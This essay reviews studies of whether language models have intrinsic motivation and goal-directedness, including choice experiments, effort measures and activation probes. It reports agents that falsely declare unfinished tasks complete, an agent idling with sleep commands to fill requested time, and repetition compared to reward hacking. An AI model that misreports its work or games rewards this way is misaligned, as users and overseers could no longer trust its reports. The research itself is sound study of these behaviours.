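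The point about external inputs is easier to investigate. A prompt has to start every run, but it may leave the model some choice, as a school bell starts a free period and pupils decide how to spend it. The question is how far the prompt determines what the model does next. Franceschelli and Musolesi don't think a model with interests of its own would be entirely welcome, since it might pursue something useless to people or escape their control.

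In reinforcement learning, by contrast, "intrinsic reward" is a training signal that developers use alongside or instead of the environment's own score. For example, in *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues trained a game-playing agent on rewards derived from Llama 2's preferences.

### Choosing questions on a simulated website

In *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a question-and-answer site modelled on Quora and let GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B browse it. One version of the site had 60 general questions written by GPT-4, five on each of 12 topics, and the other had 36 science questions from a list published by the journal *Science*. In each turn, a model opened a question and could read, like or write answers and comments. It then opened another question or left. The researchers shuffled the questions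 before every choice and cleared the conversation after every turn. They ran 100 turns per model and repeated each experiment three times.

Deci timed how long people kept working on puzzles, but time is hard to interpret for a model, so Wu and colleagues counted how often models opened each question. When the site showed no popularity figures, all four models opened some questions often and others rarely. Technology and science were among every model's top three general topics, while at least three models rarely opened questions about arts and culture or about history and society.

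In the second condition, the site displayed each question's views, likes and answers, which all started at zero. Every model's choices became more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all questions get equally many views and close to 1 if a single question gets them all. The same questions tended to be popular in both conditions, with rank correlations from 0.59 (Llama 3.1, general questions) to 0.84 (GPT-4o, science questions).

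Wu and colleagues describe the extra concentration as social influence, similar to people's tendency to follow a majority. But the figures recorded only the model's own earlier visits, which it couldn't remember, so it was following its own past choices. The third condition is a better test of the figures' influence. The researchers gave nine of the least popular questions 50 views each before the first turn. The models then opened these questions significantly more often, and some became very popular, although most of the old favourites stayed popular too. The questions hadn't changed, so the popularity figures must have affected the choices.

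### Is a stable topic bias an interest?

Wu and colleagues treat the choices made without popularity figures as the counterpart of intrinsic motivation. However, their prompt told the model to rate every question from 0 to 5 and to choose based on various aspects of the question and "your interests". The model was therefore following an instruction to act on its interests, which differs from having a free period. Whenever it decided to write an answer, another prompt told it to attract as many comments as possible. Later in the same turn, this extrinsic goal could have led the model to open questions that many people care about.

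The topics also overlap more than the results suggest. A question about developing renewable energy to combat climate change counts as technology, while one about the benefits and challenges of renewable energy counts as environment. Neuroscience was popular with all four models, but it had only three questions, one of which is whether it is possible to predict the future. One attractive question could make the whole topic look popular.

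Even a real and stable bias might not be an interest, just as a loaded die favours one number without being interested in it. A model may select questions about artificial intelligence because they are common in its training text, or because it predicts what visitors to such a site would click on.

People's interests also come partly from what they have read, so the bias could still be an interest despite its origin. But an interest should show up in more than one setting, and the correlations of 0.59 to 0.84 come from one site, with the same questions and almost the same prompt. Calling the bias an interest would be easier to defend if the models still favoured technology when choosing from a library catalogue or a list of films, with no mention of interests in the prompt.

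### Can self-reports separate two kinds of motivation?

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to rate each question from 1 to 100 on six criteria. They classed three as intrinsic (personal goals or interests, the chance of an insight, and discomfort with uncertainty) and three as extrinsic (expert opinion, community engagement, and connections between disciplines). They excluded Llama 3.1 from this part because it either refused to rate questions on criteria such as interest or gave every question the same score.

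If the classification worked, the two groups of ratings should relate to choices differently, but often they didn't. For GPT-4o on the general questions, expert opinion had the highest correlation with views (0.77), compared with 0.57 for personal goals or interests. GPT-4's results on the science questions fit the theory better, with correlations of 0.80 for personal goals or interests and 0.22 for community engagement. The classification itself is also doubtful, because it treats a connection between physics and biology as an extrinsic reason to choose a question, though many people would find such a question interesting in itself.

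The researchers then ran a factor analysis of the views and the six ratings. They found two factors and concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic influences follow relatively independent pathways. But in five of the six analyses they used an orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, so the independence was built into the method. An oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, could have shown how separate they were.

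Finding two separate factors would show how the model's ratings group together, but not that either factor caused a choice. To show causation, researchers have to change one influence and hold the other constant, as Wu and colleagues did when they added 50 views to unpopular questions.

### Choosing goals in a potion game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), by Molinaro, August and colleagues, uses a game in which the player decides what to learn. In each round, the player picks one of six potions as a goal, selects either two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was right. The recipes never change, and knowing some of them helps with others. After a practice phase with assigned goals, the player chooses goals freely for 144 rounds, in six blocks of 24. A surprise test then covers every recipe.

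Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people from an earlier study with 50 runs of each of five models. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. The people received no additional pay or course credit for learning recipes and didn't know about the test, so the researchers regard their learning as largely intrinsically motivated.

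One of the main measures was the entropy of a player's goals:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of rounds in which the player picked potion i. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for a player who picks all six equally often. A player who picks one potion 140 times and a second potion 4 times has an entropy of 0.13. The table shows the averages.

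| Player | Correct while learning | Correct in the test | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous goal | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |

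GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17%, about what a player would get from knowing one of the six recipes. Molinaro and colleagues compare this repetition to reward hacking, which means exploiting a known way to get positive feedback. GPT-5 didn't favor any position in the list, so it probably settled on whichever easy potion it solved first. That looks more like a preference for being right than an interest in a particular potion.

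Claude's favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs, although the potions and their recipes differed between versions of the game. In most runs, it never found that potion's recipe during the free rounds. On average, Claude chose two-ingredient potions about as often as people did, but its rate varied enormously between runs, probably because it stayed with the first potion whether it was easy or hard. The similar averages therefore don't show that Claude and people like the same level of challenge.

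Gemini came closest to the human pattern. It learned nearly all the recipes and often moved between goals, although its entropy was significantly lower than people's. Asking models to reason step by step had opposite effects on Gemini and GPT-5. Gemini then repeated its previous goal in only 30% of rounds, while GPT-5 did so in 98%. Telling the models they were student participants made little difference. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude's accuracy from 7% to 45%, but it still repeated its goal 96% of the time.

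GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment, and all five models have since been superseded. The conclusions held when the newer GPT-5.4 played an online version of the game that matched the human one.

The results show that models and people choose goals differently, but they don't show that people were intrinsically motivated and most models weren't. A person who brews the same potion 140 times will probably get bored, and boredom could lead them to vary their choices even if they have no interest in learning. The researchers also compared the spread of scores across 175 people with the spread across 50 runs of the same model, which should vary less regardless of motivation.

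### What models do when told to do what they want

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave models no list of options. He ran six models in a loop of ten cycles and told each in its prompt that "you have no external task and can do what you want". At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note that it received at the start of the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when the model wrote first.

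Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: the model produced something in a project over several cycles, experimented on its own thinking, or philosophised about its own nature. In one project, OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which ants leave a repellent scent, and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the code, so it checked the code step by step and found four bugs. In one run, Gemini incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. The table shows the number of runs of each kind and the average number of messages to the operator.

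| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus were strikingly consistent across runs, but each was run only three times. Szeider also set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes similar runs more likely than a higher setting would. Within a run, the model kept reading its own notes, so an early choice of topic could carry through all ten cycles.

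The prompt wasn't neutral either. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said it must choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have broken the instructions. It also explained the loop and the memory in detail, which made the model's own situation an obvious topic. The operator may also have influenced what the models wrote about. The three models that wrote to the operator most often were also the ones that wrote about themselves in every run. In one Opus run, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the model focused its final reflections on finitude. Talkative models may just be more introspective, but running the experiment without an operator would show whether the replies affect the choice of topic.

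Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and built-in biases rather than self-awareness. Asking the models about experience didn't clarify anything, because their answers conflicted. All six models rated the 18 histories on a ten-point scale from no experience to fully human experience. GPT-5 gave its own histories an average of 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave those same histories 7.3.

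Models also suggest different activities from those people suggest. Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap: The Divergence Between Human and LLM-Generated Tasks*, found that GPT-4o's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract than people's, even when the prompt described the psychological factors that drive people's choices. The model's tasks nevertheless seemed more fun and novel. Its ability to describe enjoyable activities isn't evidence of what it would choose to do.

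### The overjustification effect

Deci reported that people lost interest in puzzles after he stopped paying them to solve them, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. Madrian explains in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* that traditional economic models predict people will do more of an activity when paid, while many psychologists expect payment to crowd out the pleasure and lead people to do less of it later without pay.

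One explanation of overjustification comes from Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their motives partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has solved puzzles for money may conclude that they did it for the money. If so, the most effective rewards should reduce interest in the activity the most, because they look most like the reason for doing it. Williams reviewed the evidence in *Reinforcement, behaviour constraint, and the overjustification effect* and found that it suggested the opposite. Promised rewards have hardly improved models' work. If self-perception theory is right, such weak incentives should cause little overjustification, but on Williams's reading they might still cause some.

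No published study seems to have tested the effect on language models. The calculation would be simple. Suppose that models in the paid group solve six puzzles in a free period before payment and three afterwards, while those in the unpaid group go from six to five. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

(3 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −2

Deci's experiment needs more adapting because a model doesn't remember earlier sessions as his participants did. If each session is a new conversation, both groups get the same prompt in the last one, and the expected effect is zero whatever the model's motivation. The last prompt therefore has to include a record of the payment.

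That creates a new problem, because a model may continue with whatever it did before. GPT-5 repeated its previous goal in 93% of rounds in the potion game, and such a strong habit could hide a loss of interest. The experiment would work better with a model that switches activities more often, as Gemini did. The unpaid group should also have an equally long history of solving puzzles, so that only the payment differs.

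Even if the paid group then solved fewer puzzles, those models might have inferred that the user stopped wanting puzzles solved when the payments ended. To test the self-perception account, researchers could show other models the same history but attribute it to another assistant. If these models also solved fewer puzzles, by the same amount, the effect wouldn't depend on what a model concluded about its own motives.

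Researchers could also make an experience last by changing the model's weights, but training that rewards puzzle-solving would probably make the model choose more puzzles afterwards. The training method itself would cause that increase, so the experiment wouldn't test overjustification. Whichever method researchers use, the activity should be unfamiliar so that the model can't reproduce Deci's result from memory.

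## How can trying be told apart from being able?

When a model does a task badly, the result alone doesn't show whether it lacked the skill or didn't use it. To help tell these apart, Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness by testing a model on the separate parts of a task, using those results to estimate how well it could do the whole task, and comparing that estimate with how well it actually does.

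Their measure covers only the given goal, so a low score doesn't mean that the model was pursuing some other goal of its own.

### Actual performance and full capability

The definition places a model's performance on a scale between random behaviour and full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (full-capability return − random return)

The return is the average result on the task, such as the height of a tower in centimetres. Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower from two of them. It can measure the blocks, but the readings contain errors. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. A perfect choice makes one of 17.5 cm on average, because the tallest of five such blocks averages 9.17 cm and the second tallest 8.33 cm.

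Now suppose that the model would average 17.0 cm if it used its measuring skill fully, and that it actually averages 16.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is

(16.4 − 15.0) ÷ (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.70

Compared with a perfect choice, the same towers would score 1.4 ÷ 2.5 = 0.56. The half centimetre between 17.0 and 17.5 is due to limited ability, so the definition doesn't count it against the model. A less able model that could average at most 16.4 cm, and did, would score 1.0. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what it could do.

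### Estimating what a model could do

The full-capability return is the difficult part to measure because nobody can observe it directly. For the two-block tower, the main skill is estimating heights. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the researchers tell the model that it may take as many readings as it likes. In a separate subtask, the model estimates the height of a single block, and the researchers record its error. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size but always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates.

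For example, the true heights might be 9.2, 8.8, 8.5, 6.1 and 5.4 cm. The simulation draws an error for each block from the model's recorded errors, say +0.1, −0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4, so the estimates are 9.3, 8.3, 8.8, 5.9 and 5.8 cm. The simulated builder stacks the first and third blocks and gets 17.7 cm instead of 18.0. The average height over 10,000 such simulations is the full-capability return.

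Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, shown in the table.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of roughly equal height | Listing possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
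| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers move by move | The three skills above, and building two specified towers |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, the software replaced a move with a random one 20% of the time and inserted a distracting Wikipedia passage 20% of the time. The puzzles were small. Even five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, ignoring the order within each tower.

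The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds (different starting set-ups) each time. All eight models are now obsolete, so their scores describe that generation.

### What the block experiments found

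Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but by too little to be certain. On the plan-and-execute task, both sometimes failed to build the best towers, but their goal-directedness was very high because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when it was one step of a larger task.

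All the models took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings. It didn't take any more, and the towers it built weren't the best possible.

Taking fewer readings isn't always a sign of low effort, though. In an information-gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the others once, and built the best tower. More readings of the short blocks wouldn't have improved it. The formula accounts for this because it depends on the tower, not the number of readings. Most of the models didn't save readings this cleverly, and built worse towers than they could have.

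The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But the tasks share an environment and several skills, and the combined task requires all of those skills. Finding the same order across block stacking, web research and programming would be more convincing evidence of a general property. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

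They also tested two prompts on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its estimated full capability.

The researchers excluded runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare for the larger and newer models but happened occasionally for the smaller ones. If some of those models failed because they lost track of the goal, excluding those runs made them look more goal-directed than they were.

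### Giving up and carrying on

Everitt and colleagues compared their scores with two tests of persistence. In the falling-tower task, a model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height. The model then reads that strong winds caused the collapse and make building very difficult, and it can either stop or start again. In one run, an older version of GPT-4 lost a tower of five blocks and stopped, concluding that building might not be feasible in the wind. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15.

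The task resembles the anagram persistence test and has the same weakness. GPT-4 may have stopped because it believed the message, not because it lacked motivation. The message also presents stopping as an acceptable option. The models' willingness to rebuild matched the order of their goal-directedness scores except for the three Gemini models, a large exception in a set of eight.

The other test counts how many readings a model takes when its only task is to estimate one block's height. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a progressive-ratio task, but here each reading takes the same work and adds less information than the last. For a 9 cm block, the average of the readings has a typical error of 0.9 cm after one reading, 0.45 cm after four and 0.3 cm after nine. A model that stops after nine may have little motivation to go on, or it may treat 0.3 cm as accurate enough. Ranking the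 models by their median number of readings gave the same order as ranking them by goal-directedness score, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ranking by mean matched much less well because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

The closest parallel to unsolvable anagrams comes from programming. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software to repair and then blocked the repairs, for instance by making the files read-only. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent saw enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, typically within the first ten of 80 permitted steps. Even so, 34.0% of the runs used all 80 steps. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human cut that share to 6.7%.

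If we measured motivation by the number of steps, the agents that kept trying to edit a read-only file would score highest, even though they made no progress on the repair. The effect of the hand-over tool also suggests that many of them continued because they had no obvious way to stop.

### Does a low score mean low effort?

The formula assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small subtasks. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them and submitted an answer that was 0.2 cm off, although it could have taken thirty. If thirty readings per block raised the full-capability return in the earlier example from 17.0 to 17.4 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 1.4 ÷ 2.4 = 0.58 instead of 0.70. The score measures how much less of its ability a model uses on a large task than on a small one, so a model that was equally careless on both could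 score 1.0.

Everitt and colleagues reply that their results support the assumption. They argue that if small tasks didn't require less motivation, the models would either be fully goal-directed or do worse only because of the longer conversation. But this shows at most that the models tried harder on the small tasks, not that they tried as hard as they could.

In a test of the effect of conversation length, the Gemini models measured each block in turn and then built the towers, all in one conversation. They generally did better than on the ordinary task, even though the conversation was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker results on the ordinary task. But the step-by-step version also told the models what to do next, so they may have done better because they no longer had to plan.

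Planning matters because the simulated builder always knows how to combine its skills. If a real model doesn't, its confusion is scored as a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though in three tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best.

More complicated tasks could easily break this assumption. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that showing models examples of simple tasks could make them worse at a task that combined those tasks, because they struggled to recognise and assemble the skills. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Qwen3 8B was trained to draw a chess board from a one-line description of the position,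 to reason about drawn boards, and to convert boards back into one-line descriptions. The model got almost nothing exactly right when it had to do all three in sequence, while a version trained on the whole sequence got 91% right.

If each of the three steps worked 95% of the time, we would expect the whole sequence to succeed about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With actual success near zero, the formula would give a goal-directedness near zero, although nothing suggests that the model wasn't trying.

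Another possible explanation is that developers trained the models to limit their output and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and compare it to an animal saving energy while it looks for food. The score still correctly records how fully the model pursued the goal in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model had little motivation to work on the tower or had learned to be brief about everything.

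Developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, now deliberately build in this trade-off. The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training the model with an effort level from 1 to 100 in its prompt. The model lost reward for each reasoning token, and the penalty shrank exponentially as the level rose. The developers therefore trained it to give short answers at level 5.

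*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that effort settings act like a fixed multiplier on computation. At high effort, models used far more computation on tasks they could already solve at low effort, and they failed some of those tasks, though some of the failures may be due to chance because each agent task ran only once. A reasoning model could therefore have a different goal-directedness score at each setting. If researchers estimated a model's capabilities at high effort and then tested it at low effort, its score would mostly reflect the effort setting.

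### Definitions based on predicting behaviour

Other definitions measure how well assuming a goal explains what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They predict its moves in two ways, first assuming that it moves at random and then assuming that it is after the cheese but makes mistakes. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move is −0.69 for the first prediction and −0.50 for the second. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here.

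The capability-based and prediction-based measures can give different results. If poor eyesight keeps the first mouse from finding the cheese more than 80% of the time, the capability-based measure gives it 1.0, because it does as well as it can. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets a negative score on that measure but 0.69 on the prediction-based one, because its moves are as predictable as those of a mouse that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign in such cases would fix this.

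In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead measure goal-directedness as a ratio. They generate some policies (rules for choosing actions) that nearly maximise a randomly chosen reward, and others by a less goal-directed method, such as choosing actions at random. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second. If each method produces half the policies and a classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from the first, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

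In small artificial environments, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place. Xu and Rivera also compared copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B trained with feedback on either a few tokens per text or all of them. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activations, even on a second set of maths problems. However, it had learned to recognise a training method, and it is an assumption that sparse feedback makes a language model more goal-directed.

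Neither definition requires a list of skills, so both are useful when nobody knows how to break a task into parts. But they are less suited to separating trying from being able, because a skilled agent's behavior is also easier to explain as pursuing a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, for instance, a mouse that wanders is as likely to get cheese as one that does anything else. They accept that taking capability into account might solve such cases. In the formula, the full-capability and random returns would be equal, so the numerator and denominator would both be zero and the mouse would get no score, which seems right.

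Their objection about how to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each goal would lead to slightly different behaviour. Measuring each block only once is careless if the goal is to build the highest possible tower, but sensible if the goal is to build a fairly high one with little effort. The researcher decides which goal counts by choosing the return. The scores can still be useful for comparing models if they are all given the same clearly stated goal.

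### Reasoning models and long tasks

Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. No one seems to have published capability-based scores for the models of 2026, but there are other studies of goal-directedness in newer models. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses grid-world experiments to study one. There is more evidence on when newer models stop working on a task.

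An early example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing difficulty. The models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder, but past a certain point they reasoned less, despite being well below their length limits. This looks like giving up, but it could also be a habit from training, if long reasoning on very hard problems had rarely succeeded.

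*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The table shows some of the results. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what is achievable.

| Model | Share of time limit used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 41.2% |
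| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 29.1% |
| Inkling | 8% | 1.1% |

In 91% of runs, the agent submitted its work before anything cut it off. Inkling may have submitted very early because it didn't try or because it couldn't find anything to improve. Stopping early probably lowered the stronger models' scores, because all six models tested with different time limits scored higher with more time. The Claude models used about the same share of the time limit whether it was short or long. They may treat the limit as a sign of how much work the user wants, in which case when they stop depends partly on the prompt.

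Working time is also a poor measure of effort, because an agent may spend some of it idle. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a specific time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent seemed to finish the task and then ran a sleep command.

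When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times longer on average. The request had much more effect on open-ended tasks. On one optimisation problem, for example, Fable 5.1 worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10 minutes, and for about an hour when asked for two and a half hours. Its runs on other tasks may therefore have been short because it found nothing left to do.

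Agents often wrongly believe that they have finished a task. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long patient-advocacy cases, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Almost all of these agents had done some of the work, and agents often reported that an incomplete case was complete. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) found that Qwen3-Thinking stopped too early on 49% of long programming tasks, apparently because it believed its code was complete. GPT-5 more often stopped to ask whether it should proceed. Stopping for either reason leaves the task unfinished, but it isn't evidence of low motivation.

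The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) could check their remaining time and money at any time, but both research runs used less than half their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again. The study attributes this to poor calibration, since agents learn from text written by people and may underestimate how much they can do in seven hours.

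The same paper mentions a practice that could help apply the capability-based definition to long tasks. On another benchmark, PostTrainBench, GPT-5.5 was prompted to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. Researchers could prompt some copies of an agent this way and let other copies stop when they choose. Suppose the prompted copies average 50 points, the others average 40, and the unimproved starting solution scores zero. If we use that solution as the baseline in place of random behaviour, goal-directedness is at most 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. It could be lower, because even the prompted copies may not have used their full ability.

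This avoids having to divide a ten-hour job into subtasks, but an agent prompted to continue also learns that its work isn't good enough yet. A third group could get that information at the start, in an instruction to keep improving the solution until time runs out. If these copies also reached 50 points without further prompting, the others had probably misjudged how much work the user wanted.

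## Do a model's reports match what is represented inside it?

Researchers can compare a model's reports with its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, as well as with its behaviour. Nobody seems to have compared reports with activations for a model's motivation to do a task. In the closest study, models' ratings of their own interest had little relation to the signs of interest in their activations before the question. Models are better at reporting preferences that researchers have trained into them, though it isn't clear how.

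### How a linear probe works

Every layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. The list often has thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a formula that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is about revenge. To train a probe, researchers run labeled texts through the model and record the activations at a chosen position. They then fit the weights so that the sum separates texts with the property from texts without it, and test the probe on new texts.

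With three numbers instead of thousands, a probe might have the weights 2, 0 and 1 and an offset of −1.5. If a text has the activations 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, its score is

2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1.2) + 1 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5

The score is above zero, so the probe classifies the text as being about revenge.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method. The probe can also learn part of the task itself. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that probes often do well even on arbitrary labels, because they can learn which label belongs to which word.

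To find out whether a model uses information represented in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the information and check whether the model does worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls. Removing the same amount of random information should reduce performance less, and putting the right information back should restore performance.

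Researchers can also add information by steering (adding a fixed direction to the activations) or patching (copying activations from one run into another). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether it matters for a behaviour, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour. But removal is rarely precise, so the model may do worse because it lost something else.

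### Probing for a whistleblower's motives

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used probes to investigate why language models judge whistleblowers more kindly than people do. In their scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, answered a survey about each version as 200 invented respondents, rating statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others" from 1 to 6.

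When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and mostly rated duty and concern for others higher. It may have rated malice low because it doesn't represent any, or it may represent some but leave it out of its answer because its developers trained it not to accuse people.

To decide between these, Wu and Shi trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the upstairs tenant keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. He does this because he thinks people should follow rules (duty), because the dog is alone all day (concern for others), because he hopes to get the tenant's larger flat (self-interest), or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument (intent to harm). The rest of the text is the same in all four versions, so the probes can't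 identify the motive from the topic.

The researchers read the probe and the rating at the same point, just before the model would write its answer. They put both on a common scale, where texts that state a motive average 1 and texts that state its opposite average 0. Here, the opposite of intent to harm is duty, and the opposite of self-interest is concern for others. For example, if the probe's scores averaged 3 for texts stating the motive and −2 for the opposite texts, a score of 2 would become (2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.8.

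The table shows results for reports to the compliance department and to the authorities, the two cases Wu and Shi chose in advance to decide the question.

| Motive | Dr Bauer reports to | Probe | Rating | Rating minus probe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Compliance | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Concern for others | Compliance | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
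| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) |
| Self-interest | Compliance | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Intent to harm | Compliance | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Intent to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06) |

The model reported much more duty and concern for others than the probes detected. This resembles the flattering answers models give about themselves on questionnaires, although here the model was describing someone else. For self-interest and intent to harm, the intervals include zero, so Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice and isn't hiding any.

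That conclusion is less certain for intent to harm. The intervals come from retraining the probe thousands of times on random selections of the 70 events. Both estimates lie at the very bottom of their intervals, so nearly all the retrained probes gave a value closer to zero or slightly above it. The size of the gap seems to depend on which events the probe was trained on, and the model's reports may still slightly understate what is represented inside it.

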